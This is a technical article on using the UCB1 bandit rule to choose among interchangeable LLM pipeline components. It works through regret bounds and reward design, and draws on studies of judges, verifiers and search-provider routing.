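# Choosing among interchangeable LLM agent components with UCB1: exploration cost, noisy rewards and biased judges

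## The selection problem and the UCB1 rule

Many systems built on large language models (LLMs) are pipelines of components. A component is any part that someone could swap for another without changing the rest, such as a solver that drafts answers, a verifier that checks them, a search tool, or the model that fills one of these roles. Most jobs have several candidates, and nobody knows in advance which is best. A team can test the candidates beforehand, or put them all into service and have the system send more and more work to those that score well. The second approach is a case of the multi-armed bandit problem, the standard mathematical model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) gave a short rule for this problem called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".

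The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and has to decide which machine to play with each coin. The original motivation was clinical trials, where a doctor has to treat the next patient while still finding out which treatment works. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on such trials.

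A pipeline might have three variants of a solver. Variant A asks the model for an answer directly, B asks for a plan first, and C asks for a draft and then a revision. All three share the same interface, so swapping them doesn't affect the rest of the pipeline. Tasks arrive one at a time. For each task, the pipeline runs one variant and receives its score, but the team doesn't learn how the other two would have scored. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this bandit feedback. With full feedback, the team would see the scores of all three, just as an investor who buys one stock can still look up the day's change in the others. The team could get full feedback by running all three variants on every task, at roughly three times the cost.

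A, B and C are the options (arms, in the bandit literature). Each use of an option returns a reward between 0 and 1, here 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Sometimes a test suite determines whether the output passes. Often the pipeline has to rely on a judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human or an exact test, and the reward is then a judge score. An option's true quality is the average result it would get if someone assessed every output correctly, which may differ from its average judge score.

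Suppose A, B and C earn average rewards of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. An option's gap is the best average minus its own, so B's gap is 0.10 and C's is 0.20. Regret is the total reward lost by not using the best option on every task. A pipeline that has sent 100 tasks to B and 50 to C has a regret of 100 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.20 = 20, meaning that A would have produced about 20 more passes. The team cannot compute regret while the system runs, because it depends on the averages they are trying to learn, but they can use it to compare rules on paper or in simulation.

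### The rule

UCB1 works as follows.

1. Use each option once.
2. For every option, compute an index: its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n). Here t counts all trials so far, n counts the trials of that option, and ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Use the option with the largest index on the next task, record the reward, and go back to step 2.

The square root is the exploration bonus. It shrinks as an option collects trials and grows very slowly while the option is not being tried. An option can therefore rank first because it has scored well or because the pipeline has hardly tried it. *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides by Cesa-Bianchi, credits this form of the rule to a 1995 paper by Agrawal. The 2002 paper added a guarantee that holds after any number of trials, whereas the earlier results held only in the limit.

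Here is one choice in full. After 30 trials the record of the three variants is this:

| Variant | Passes / trials | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 12 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 1.503 |
| B | 7 / 10 | 0.700 | 0.825 | 1.525 |
| C | 5 / 8 | 0.625 | 0.922 | 1.547 |

UCB1 sends the next task to C, the variant with the lowest average. If C passes, its index falls only to 1.540 and it gets the following task too. If C fails, its index falls to 1.429 and the following task goes to B, whose index is 1.529.

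UCB1 is designed to make this choice, because eight trials are weak evidence about C. A variant with a true pass rate of 0.80 would pass five or fewer of eight trials about one time in five, so C could still be the best of the three. Using C once more does little harm if it is worse, and if it is better, the pipeline needs the evidence.

Without the bonus, UCB1 becomes the greedy rule, under which the pipeline tries each variant once and then always uses the one with the highest average. Suppose A (pass rate 0.80) fails its first task while B or C passes. A's average is now 0, and the variant that passed will always have an average above 0, so A never runs again. With the pass rates above, this happens in 0.20 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.40), or about 18%, of all runs. In those runs, every later task loses at least 0.10 on average, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

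Letting a language model choose does not obviously help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM that delegated simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, each with a fixed and hidden chance of answering correctly. Before every choice the model saw both peers' records, and the prompt included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and 50 rounds per run, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, even though it was often the worse one. In a further test with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen-7B ended up on the worse peer in 50% of runs, with a regret of 20.0. UCB1 never ended up on the worse peer, and its regret was 9.8.

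In one intermediate condition, Choi and colleagues put the UCB formula in the prompt and left the arithmetic to the model, and lock-in on the worse peer fell only to 23.3%. In another, an external calculator supplied the finished scores for the model to read, and lock-in fell to zero and regret to 9.9. These are small or older models, and newer ones may well do better. But the index takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to have a model compute it.

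### Where the bonus comes from

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that the observed average of s independent rewards between 0 and 1 falls below the true average by c or more. The bound is exp(−2sc²). Auer and colleagues set c = √(2 ln t / s), so the s cancels and the bound becomes exp(−4 ln t), or t⁻⁴. At t = 30, that is about one in 800,000.

So an option's average plus its bonus is a ceiling that its true average almost certainly does not exceed, and UCB1 picks the option with the highest ceiling. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the general principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner assumes the most favourable state of the world compatible with the data and does what would be best there. In the example, all three ceilings are still above 1 after 30 trials. No average reward can exceed 1, so each ceiling on its own gives no information about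 A, B or C. Only the order of the ceilings matters, and it still favours options with fewer trials.

The error chance is set as low as t⁻⁴ because the number of trials each variant gets under UCB1 depends on the scores, and a variant with a bad start gets fewer. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), another textbook, singles this out as the delicate point of the proof, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of trials fixed in advance. The proof therefore requires the ceiling to hold at every count the variant might have reached, and adds up all the chances of failure. At step t there are at most t possible counts for the best variant and t for a weaker one. That gives at most t² pairs, each with a failure chance of at most 2t⁻⁴, for a total of at most 2/t². Summed over any number of steps, this is no more than π²/3, a little over 3. If the error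 chance declined more slowly, a crude sum like this one could grow with the number of tasks.

The 2 under the square root is therefore partly an artefact of one proof. The 2025 textbook uses 3/2, and Choi and colleagues used 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a finer argument gives the same logarithmic growth in regret for any value above 1/2. The constant can change which component is selected. In the worked example, the pipeline still selects C with a value of 3/2, but it selects B with a value of 1 (1.283 against 1.282 for A) and would select A with no bonus. Anyone who reports results "with UCB1" should give the constant.

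### What the regret bound guarantees

Write T for the total number of tasks and Δ for an option's gap. Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCB1 is at most

8 × (sum of ln T / Δ over the weaker options) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of all the gaps).

The first part grows with the logarithm of T, so going from 1,000 tasks to 1,000,000 only doubles it. The second part is a small constant, about 4.3 times the sum of the gaps.

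UCB1 uses a weaker option in place of the best one only if at least one of three conditions holds: the best option's average is below its true value by more than its bonus, the weaker option's average is above its true value by more than its bonus, or the weaker option's bonus is still larger than half its gap. The first two conditions are rare by Hoeffding's inequality, and they account for the π²/3 term. The third no longer holds once the weaker option has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials, because by then its bonus, √(2 ln T / n), has shrunk to Δ/2. Each of those trials adds Δ to the expected regret, for a total of 8 ln T / Δ. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) shows that nearly the same reasoning covers most rules in this family, because it requires only that the margin of uncertainty shrink with repeated use until it is smaller than the gap.

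Halving the gap Δ therefore quadruples the bound on trials of the worse option and doubles the bound on regret. As the gap approaches zero, the regret bound goes to infinity, even though the regret from an option can never exceed T × Δ, which shrinks with the gap. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi combine these two limits to obtain a bound that does not require knowing the gaps and grows roughly as √(KT ln T) for K options. The worst case is a gap of middling size, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough to add substantial regret.

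Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that performs acceptably on every problem of this kind must try each weaker option a number of times proportional to ln T, so no such rule can do fundamentally better than logarithmic growth. Auer and colleagues compare UCB1's constant, 8/Δ², with the Lai–Robbins constant, which is never more than 1/(2Δ²). UCB1's guarantee is therefore at least sixteen times looser than the theoretical optimum. For a few thousand tasks, the guaranteed bound on loss can even exceed the loss from always using the worst option, so it is a poor guide to how many trials UCB1 will actually use.

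The bound also applies to average regret over many hypothetical runs, but a team has only one run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warn that the probability of a very bad run, in which regret is proportional to the number of tasks, falls only as a power of that number. They add that this probability cannot fall much faster for rules that, like UCB1, are not given the number of tasks in advance.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie in a known range, here 0 to 1, and that each option's average reward stays fixed. The basic version also assumes that rewards are independent draws, but Auer and colleagues note that this assumption can be relaxed. Scores of different options may depend on one another, and successive scores of one option need not be fully independent, provided that its expected next score is the same whatever its earlier scores were. Tasks that arrive in random order satisfy this condition,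 but tasks that arrive in batches of hard and easy ones may not. A solver whose provider updates the underlying model without notice does not satisfy it either.

Some real uses of UCB1 violate the fixed-average assumption. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system in which several LLMs propose edits to a program and the best results become the starting point for further edits. A rule based on UCB1 decides which LLM proposes next. The edited program's raw score would be a poor reward because programs improve over the run, so models chosen later would look better. The system instead measures improvement over a baseline (the better of the parent program and the initial one), counts any decline as zero, and gives the rule exp(improvement) − 1, scaled to the range of rewards seen so far. *MadEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for improving algorithms in cosmology,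 adopts the same approach. It reports that light models often suffice early on and that stronger ones become more useful later, when the code is well optimised. The approach is sensible, but the 2002 theorem does not strictly apply to it, because an LLM's chance of improving a program still changes as the program gets better.

Lange and colleagues use the exponential in that reward to favour bold edits over safe ones. Suppose one model improves the program by 0.1 every time, and another improves it by 1.0 once in twelve attempts and otherwise not at all. The first has the higher average improvement, 0.10 against 0.083. After the transformation, the second has the higher average reward, 0.143 against 0.105, so UCB1 will eventually choose it more often. Both rankings are legitimate. The theorem guarantees only that UCB1 finds the option with the highest average of whatever reward it receives.

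A biased judge can lead UCB1 to choose the worse component. Suppose the true quality of A is 0.80 and that of C is 0.60, but the judge favors revised drafts and passes 75% of A's outputs and 85% of C's. The theorem's assumptions still hold, since the rewards are bounded and their averages are fixed. UCB1 will therefore send nearly all tasks to C, and its regret measured in judge scores will grow only logarithmically, but the pipeline will lose 0.20 in true quality on each of those tasks. More trials only reinforce the wrong choice, so a judge's preference for one component needs to be tested separately.

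### Losing little, or naming the best

Regret is the right measure when outcomes during the trials matter. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the subjects are ill, and those who get the worse treatment suffer for it. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream cares mainly about which formula to sell, not how each one affects the test subjects' skin. The company's problem is best-arm identification, which is measured by the gap between the best option and the one the tester finally chooses. The paper calls this gap simple regret.

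Bubeck and colleagues prove that, past a certain point, the smaller the regret a rule guarantees during the trials, the larger the error it must risk in the final choice. Intuitively, a good option can have an unlucky start, and the chance that its record is still misleadingly bad falls exponentially with the number of trials it gets. UCB1 gives an option that looks poor only about ln T of the T trials, so this chance falls only as a power of T. Testing all K options equally gives each one T/K trials, so the chance of error falls exponentially in T.

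If each option gets m trials and the one with the highest average is chosen, the expected loss from that choice is at most the sum of Δ × exp(−Δ²m) over the weaker options, where Δ is an option's gap from the best. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.20, this bound is 0.04 with a hundred trials per variant and below 0.00001 with a thousand. The regret during testing is 30 lost passes in the first case and 300 in the second. If the tasks come from a stored test set, those lost passes affect no users.

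With many options and a moderate budget, however, testing every option equally often gives each one too few trials. Bubeck and colleagues find that UCB-type sampling, which soon concentrates on the most promising options, then makes the better final choice. In their simulations, it was also better to choose the option with the highest average than the one with the most trials. Other algorithms are designed specifically to identify the best option. Some take a fixed budget of trials and minimise the chance of choosing the wrong option. Others take a required confidence, such as 95%, and stop as soon as the evidence reaches it, whereas UCB1 has no stopping rule.

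In LLM work the two goals often correspond to two stages of a project. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool for the stage before release. It takes a pipeline, a pool of candidate models and a labelled evaluation set, searches the possible assignments of models to roles, and returns those with the best trade-offs between accuracy, cost and latency. Its ten search algorithms include bandit methods, but its output is a recommendation, so trying a poor combination during the search wastes only computation. If the solver variants in the running example send their answers straight to users, poor choices affect those users. UCB1 is then a reasonable choice, as long as nobody later treats its log as a fair comparison of A, B and C, because its estimates are least accurate for the variants it chose least often.

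## Setting up the options and the reward

Before the first task arrives, UCB1 needs a list of options and a rule that turns each use of an option into a number between 0 and 1. Listing the options was easy for solver variants A, B and C because only one component of the pipeline varied. Most teams can vary several components at once. A pipeline might have a solver, a verifier and a planner that decides how to approach each question, with a handful of candidate models for each role.

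### One bandit per role, or one for whole combinations

The team can run a separate bandit for each role. On every task the planner's bandit picks a planner, the solver's bandit picks a solver, and both receive the score of the final answer. Or the team can run a single bandit whose options are whole combinations, such as "planner 2 with solver 3", each with its own record.

A separate bandit for each role needs fewer trials than one bandit over all combinations. With nine models and two roles, every task tests one planner and one solver, so nine tasks are enough to try each model once in both roles. A bandit over combinations has 9 × 9 = 81 options and needs 81 tasks to try each once. The number of combinations is the number of models raised to the power of the number of roles, so nine models make 729 combinations in three roles, 59,049 in five and about 4.8 million in seven. Pipelines with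 five to seven tasks are common. *Rethinking Query Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) drew on 62 real deployments to construct and analyse 9,000 pipelines, most often of that length. Not every task needs a language model, but even three models in five roles make 243 combinations.

The drawback of separate bandits is that they assume a good planner is good with any solver. The *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, published in April 2026, tested that assumption on all 81 planner-solver pairs of nine models in a question-answering pipeline. It used 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The planner receives the question and should delegate it to the solver, which has the search tools. The best pair had Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model, as planner and Claude Opus 4.6 as solver, and it scored 74.27%. Claude Opus 4.6 in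 both roles scored 31.71% and ranked 79th, although it was the strongest of the nine models on its own.

Opus, the strong planner, failed because it often answered questions from memory instead of delegating them, so the pipeline didn't search for the facts. According to the logs, the pipeline never called the solver in seven of the nine pairs with Opus as planner. Ministral delegated more reliably and left the hard part to a model that could search.

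This excerpt from the full results shows how much one role depends on the other. Rows are planners, columns are solvers, and values are accuracies in per cent.

| Planner | Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 74.27 | 68.70 | 32.42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.59 | 62.15 | 64.11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31.71 | 31.95 | 31.77 |

Replacing Haiku with Opus as solver adds 42 points if the planner is Ministral, half a point if it is gpt-oss-120b, and nothing if it is Opus. A team that started with Opus in both roles and tested solvers first would conclude that the choice of solver makes no difference. Reputation was no better as a guide, since when the AgentOpt developers asked a strong language model to propose combinations from descriptions of the models, its picks averaged 34% on this task.

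Separate bandits might still have worked here. Averaged over all nine solvers, the best planner is Claude 3 Haiku (62.8%), followed by gpt-oss-120b (62.6%) and Ministral (61.0%). Averaged over all nine planners, the best solver is Opus (62.0%). Choosing each role by its average therefore gives Claude 3 Haiku with Opus, which scored 73.25%, the second-best result of the 81 combinations. The full results do not support a claim as strong as the one DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind AgentOpt, made in a March 2026 post, that no layer-by-layer optimisation would ever discover the advantage of a weak planner with a strong solver. Real bandits face a harder problem than this calculation suggests, because each soon stops choosing its models evenly, and its changing choices shift the other's average rewards.

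The same post also gives a different figure for Opus in both roles, about 73%, compared with 74.8% for Ministral with Opus. The 41-point gap between the two figures for Opus in both roles is too large to be chance on about 200 questions, so the pipeline, the prompts or the scoring probably changed between the runs. The April figures are better documented, since all nine pairs with Opus as planner scored between 31.7% and 32.0%, which fits the logs. But the size of the effect depends on the implementation, and a prompt that forbids the planner from answering might remove most of it.

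Other pipelines show weaker dependence. In AgentOpt's mathematics pipeline, one model answers and another criticises the answer. When Haiku 4.5 answered, accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 94.5% with all nine critics, but it ranged from below 60% to 90% when the weaker Claude 3 Haiku answered, presumably because a weak first answer leaves the critic more to correct.

Even moderate dependence between steps can change which model is best. In *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks*, Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong (2025) compared seven models at predicting a diagnosis from medical reports. When the models received the full report, a specialised medical model came first with 42%. When they received a summary instead, the medical model fell to 38% and a Llama model led with 43%.

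Their method still chooses a model for each role separately, but it makes the choices in sequence. It picks the summariser, reads the summary, and only then picks the model that makes the diagnosis. A small neural network for each pairing of subtask and model predicts the reward. Later choices can therefore depend on earlier ones without a list of all combinations. However, every subtask needs its own reward, so someone has to define what makes a summary or a plan good. If the planner's reward measured only how sensible its output looked, Opus might still have scored well while leaving the solver idle. *Compass* (2026) describes a system called Optimas that addresses this by keeping a local reward for each component and aligning it with the result of the whole pipeline.

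Some selection methods need fewer trials because they make assumptions about how components combine. In *SCOPE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one method that treats components as independent and another that assumes a better model in any role never lowers overall quality. They argue that these assumptions rarely hold in practice, and AgentOpt's planner result is a counterexample to the second.

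A team can test whether two roles depend on each other before deciding whether to combine them. For a planner and a solver, it can take two candidates for each role, run all four pairs on the same tasks, and check whether the better solver stays better when the planner changes. If the order reverses by more than chance would explain, the two roles belong in one option. Otherwise, they can keep separate bandits. With three planners, three solvers and three formatters for the final report, joining only the planner and the solver gives one bandit with nine options and one with three, instead of a single bandit with 27.

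### Where the reward comes from

The second decision is what number to use as an option's reward. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists the forms that feedback can take: a click or a graded score, one quantity or several, immediate or delayed, clean or noisy. An LLM pipeline usually has three possible sources for the reward, and they differ most in what they can miss.

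Exact tests are the preferred source of reward wherever they exist. A test suite or a comparison with a known answer gives the same result for the same output every time, whatever its style. It misses flaws it doesn't cover, such as a security hole in code that passes the tests. It can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "5.0" where the key has "5". This error affects selection if one solver habitually writes its answers differently from the others.

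Later user outcomes, such as whether a customer reopened a support ticket or a developer kept the suggested code, come second. They can reveal failures that no test author anticipated, because they are close to what the pipeline is for. But they miss errors that users don't notice, and users who give up without leaving a trace. They also arrive late and depend on many things besides the component. Chen and colleagues count delayed feedback and the difficulty of crediting the right step among the main obstacles to learning which tools a model should use.

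Judge scores are the last choice, because a judge can miss any kind of error, including those a test or a user would catch, and can prefer one component's style. They are still the most widely available source, since a judge can score an essay or a plan within seconds, even when no test exists and no user has reacted yet. A sensible compromise is to give 0 to any output that fails an exact test, use the judge score for the rest, and log user outcomes for later comparison.

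Whatever the source of the reward, every use of an option has to produce one, including the uses that crash or time out. A bandit that skipped unfinished tasks would favour components that fail to finish the hard ones. In AgentOpt's mathematics results, the winning pair, Opus with Haiku 4.5 as critic, has an accuracy of 98.84% on a set of 200 problems, but this average probably leaves out problems that the pair did not complete. An accuracy over all 200 problems would be a multiple of half a percentage point, whereas 98.84% fits 170 correct answers out of 172. The total of 14,961 evaluations is also 1,239 short of the 16,200 needed to test 81 pairs on 200 problems. If the 28 missing problems were failures of the model, and not of the network or the provider, the pair's accuracy would be 85%. Haiku 4.5 with Qwen3 32B as critic reached 94.5%, which fits 189 out of 200.

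### Combining quality and speed

Search tools complicate the reward because users care about speed as well as quality. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, May 2026) examines providers that offer the same function behind the same interface. An agent can call "web search" in the same way whether Tavily, Brave or DuckDuckGo handles the request, so the providers are natural options for a bandit.

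A common reward for this choice adds the two concerns together:

reward = α × quality − (1 − α) × latency,

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and α is the weight on quality. Chu and colleagues show with α = 0.4 how this can go wrong. A provider with quality 0.1 that responds instantly earns 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. A provider with quality 0.65 and the maximum latency earns 0.4 × 0.65 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.34. The bandit will learn to send its queries to the provider that is fast and nearly useless. In this example any α above about 0.65 reverses the ranking, but for every fixed α some other pair of providers produces the same mistake.

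Their alternative divides quality by the time a call takes:

reward = quality / (1 + latency / budget).

The budget is a response time set by the operator, 1.5 seconds in the experiments. The formula counts each call as one unit of service time plus its latency divided by the budget, and the reward is quality per unit of that time. A provider with zero quality therefore gets zero reward at any speed. If the slow provider's latency equals the budget, its reward is 0.65 / 2 = 0.325, compared with 0.1 for the instant one. Its latency would have to exceed 5.5 times the budget for its reward to drop below 0.1.

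The ratio also stays between 0 and 1, as UCB1 requires, whereas the additive reward can be negative and needs shifting. But the ratio still trades quality against speed. An instant provider with quality 0.55 beats a perfect one that uses the whole budget (0.55 against 0.50), a result few operators of a medical or legal service would accept. A larger budget reduces the weight on speed.

A provider's score also depends on how the bandit computes the average. Suppose a provider has quality 1 and alternates between instant responses and responses that take twice the budget. Averaging the reward call by call gives (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67, while dividing average quality by one plus the average latency gives 0.50. Plain UCB1 averages call by call, so it favours providers with erratic latency. Chu and colleagues estimate quality and latency separately, then combine the two averages.

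The full system, LQM-ContextRoute, also predicts each provider's quality from a numerical representation of the query. It tracks latency with a moving average that favours recent calls, and adds an exploration bonus that shrinks for providers already predicted to have lower quality. The main experiments replayed stored responses, with latencies drawn from simulated load patterns such as a sudden overload or a gradual slowdown. Each run had 200 queries and was repeated with 50 random seeds.

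The clearest test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The three providers were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (64% correct), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (52%) and a fast search-based provider (12%).

| Rule | Accuracy across load patterns | Mean latency | Calls within 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the Qwen model | 63–66% | 1,238 ms | 70% |
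| UCB with additive reward | 41–46% | 286 ms | 100% |
| Ratio reward, ignoring the query | 56–59% | 454 ms | 95% |
| Full LQM-ContextRoute | 58–63% | 645 ms | 90% |

The additive rule met the time limit on every call by sending much of the traffic to the provider that was usually wrong. Most of the recovery came from changing the reward, and adapting to the query added a few points.

Much of that gain disappears against a well-tuned additive reward. With the weight on quality raised to 0.9, an additive router that also adapts to the query reached 58.9% on StrategyQA, against 59.8% for LQM-ContextRoute. On the web-search providers, their scores for overlap with the correct answer were 0.581 and 0.583. The problem also arises only when a weak provider is fast. In another replay, with latencies measured on live services, the weak provider, DuckDuckGo, was usually the slowest, and the additive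 UCB rule scored 0.581 against 0.582 for the full system. The ratio is a safer default for a team that cannot tune the weight, but a large improvement is likely only where faster providers are weaker.

The quality scores during these runs came from a small judge, Llama-3.2-1B, which took 64 milliseconds on average. To test the judge, Chu and colleagues trained one router on its scores and another on the scores of a 30-billion-parameter model. The first router achieved 88% to 98% of the second's answer quality. This is weak evidence that such a small judge is good enough, because the test had only two providers and one was better on most queries, a difference that even an inaccurate judge could detect.

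SCOPE, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses a minimum quality instead of an exchange rate between quality and cost. The user names a reference configuration, such as the strongest model in every role, and the loss of quality they would accept. SCOPE searches for the cheapest configuration that meets the resulting minimum. It runs each candidate one query at a time, keeps confidence bounds on both cost and quality, and drops the candidate as soon as the bounds show that its quality is too low or that it costs more than the best one found. On three data-processing tasks, SCOPE returned configurations up to six times cheaper than those of the best competing method.

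SCOPE runs its search before release, but a live bandit can use the same idea by removing options whose average cost or latency exceeds a fixed limit and rewarding the rest on quality alone. A hard limit on each task is more difficult to enforce. Atalar and colleagues point out that the cost of a call depends on how much text the model generates, so it is known only afterwards, and that an early step that costs too much can leave too little budget for later ones.

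### Rewarding a verifier

A verifier needs a different reward from a solver, because its output is a verdict on another component's work. If a verifier received 1 whenever the pipeline's output passed, as a solver would, the highest reward would go to a verifier that passes everything.

Suppose 70% of a solver's outputs are correct. One verifier passes 90% of the correct outputs (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of the wrong ones (its specificity), so it passes 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69% of all outputs. A second verifier passes everything. If the reward is 1 for each pass, UCB1 would send nearly all the work to the second verifier. With a reward of 1 for each correct verdict instead, the first verifier averages 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.87 and the second averages 0.70.

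Counting correct verdicts is still not enough when wrong outputs are rare. If 95% of outputs are correct, a verifier that approves everything earns 0.95, while the careful verifier earns only 0.895. The team then has to decide how much more heavily to penalize passing a wrong output than failing a correct one. Here, the careful verifier scores higher once that ratio exceeds about 2.4.

All of this requires knowing which outputs are correct, at least for some of them. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, published a method for this situation in October 2026, called OMVV. It chooses among several cheap verifiers and can consult an oracle, a trusted but expensive check that says whether an answer is right. Each verifier's loss on an answer is

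λ × (score − truth)² + (1 − λ) × cost.

The score is the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is correct. The truth is the oracle's verdict, 1 or 0, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. If λ = 0.5 and the answer is wrong, a verifier that costs 0.1 and scores the answer 0.9 has a loss of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.455. One that costs 0.2 and scores it 0.3 has a loss of 0.145. With this loss, a verifier that approves everything is penalized heavily for every wrong answer.

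OMVV handles each answer as follows.

1. Pick one verifier at random, with probabilities that reflect past losses.
2. Obtain its rating and combine it with a second signal, the share of the solver's other attempts at the same question that reached the same answer.
3. Compare the combined score with two thresholds. Accept the answer above the upper one, reject it below the lower one, and query the oracle in between.
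4. Query the oracle on a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers too, without changing those decisions.
5. After any query, adjust that verifier's thresholds. After every answer, update the selection probabilities.

The random checks in step 4 are essential because, if the oracle saw only the uncertain cases, it would never correct a verifier that confidently accepted wrong answers. To keep the estimates unbiased, OMVV divides the result of each check by the probability of making that check. If it checks 5% of accepted answers, it multiplies each result by 20.

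The thresholds adjust to reach a target error rate, which was 20% in the main experiments. When the oracle finds that an answer is wrong, the upper threshold rises if the verifier accepted it and falls otherwise. The upward step is four times the downward step, so the threshold settles where the verifier accepts about one in five wrong answers.

Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV with two small Qwen models as verifiers. The verifiers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the oracle. GPT-4o-mini produced five answers to each problem, and easy and hard problems arrived in alternating blocks. The researchers compared OMVV with an earlier method that also uses two thresholds and random checks, running that method with each verifier on its own.

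| Task | Wrong answers accepted: 1.5B verifier | 3B verifier | OMVV | Accuracy: better single verifier | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 69.8% | 73.3% |
| Zebra Logic (puzzles) | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 75.0% | 85.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (algebra) | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 93.8% | 96.7% |

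OMVV also had the lowest total cost on all four tasks and queried the oracle on 15% to 25% of answers, but it rejected more correct answers than either single verifier on three of the four tasks. On MATH, the single verifiers had high error rates because both models gave even incorrect answers an average rating of about 0.83.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from choosing between verifiers. OMVV also used the agreement between the solver's attempts and learned how to combine it with the ratings, and either could explain part of the gain. On MATH and TriviaQA, the oracle was GPT-4o with the reference answer, and on the other two tasks it was a program that compared the output with the known solution. A deployed pipeline has no such answer key, so a human expert or a full test suite would have to serve as the oracle, which would cost more. The loss includes the verifier's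 own cost but not the cost of the oracle queries that its uncertainty triggers, so a team with an expensive oracle should add that cost.

OMVV is a bandit method that chooses verifiers using exponential weights rather than UCB1. After each answer, it multiplies every verifier's weight by exp(−learning rate × estimated loss), with a fixed learning rate, and then picks verifiers in proportion to their weights. UCB1's regret bound assumes that each verifier's average reward stays fixed, but that average changes when the problems get harder. The bound for exponential weights holds for any sequence of problems. Over T answers, OMVV's expected regret against the best single verifier in hindsight grows no faster than √T.

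Random selection has a second advantage when most verdicts go unchecked. OMVV can correct for unobserved losses because the probability of every choice and every check is known. UCB1 with a plain average over the checked answers would score each verifier mainly on the cases that were hardest for it.

On MATH, the probability of choosing the cheaper verifier fell from 0.55 on easy problems to 0.19 on hard ones. OMVV kept both error rates below the 20% target even when difficulty changed at every problem. Its guarantee is weaker than these results because it is relative to one fixed verifier, not the best verifier at each moment. The weights reflect all past losses, so a long run of easy problems can delay a switch. On a stream that does not change, UCB1's regret grows logarithmically, which is better than √T.

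A team with such a stable stream can keep UCB1 and calculate the reward from the loss. It sends a random sample of outputs to the trusted check, regardless of the verifier's verdict. For those outputs only, it gives the verifier a reward of 1 minus the verifier's loss.

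## How many trials exploration costs

Each task that UCB1 sends to a weaker option lowers the expected total reward. A team can estimate the total loss from the UCB1 indices before the first task arrives. The proven regret bound is too loose for this purpose.

UCB1 always uses the option with the largest index, and each use shrinks that option's bonus, so the indices stay roughly level throughout a run. For two options and 1,000 tasks, 2 ln T is 13.8. At the end of the run, therefore,

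√(13.8 / trials of the weaker option) − √(13.8 / trials of the better one) ≈ gap,

and the two counts add up to 1,000. With a gap of 0.10, the weaker option gets about 250 tasks and the better one about 750. Their bonuses are then 0.236 and 0.136, and the difference cancels the gap. The pipeline loses 250 × 0.10, or 25 successes. With a gap of 0.05, the weaker option gets about 357 tasks, but the loss is only 18.

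| Gap | Trials of the weaker option | Successes lost | Proven limit on those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 470 | 5 | 553,000 |
| 0.05 | 357 | 18 | 22,100 |
| 0.10 | 249 | 25 | 5,500 |
| 0.15 | 177 | 27 | 2,500 |
| 0.20 | 130 | 26 | 1,400 |
| 0.30 | 77 | 23 | 600 |

The last column is 8 ln T / Δ², the main term of the upper bound that Auer and colleagues proved. It exceeds the length of the run in every row but the last.

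Two papers give proofs that support the equal-index calculation. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, showed that with two options, each option's share of trials under UCB1 converges to a fixed value as the run grows, however small the gap. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, extended the result to any number of options, for rewards with normally distributed noise. In their simulations with two options and 3,000 rounds, the predicted trial counts nearly matched the average counts.

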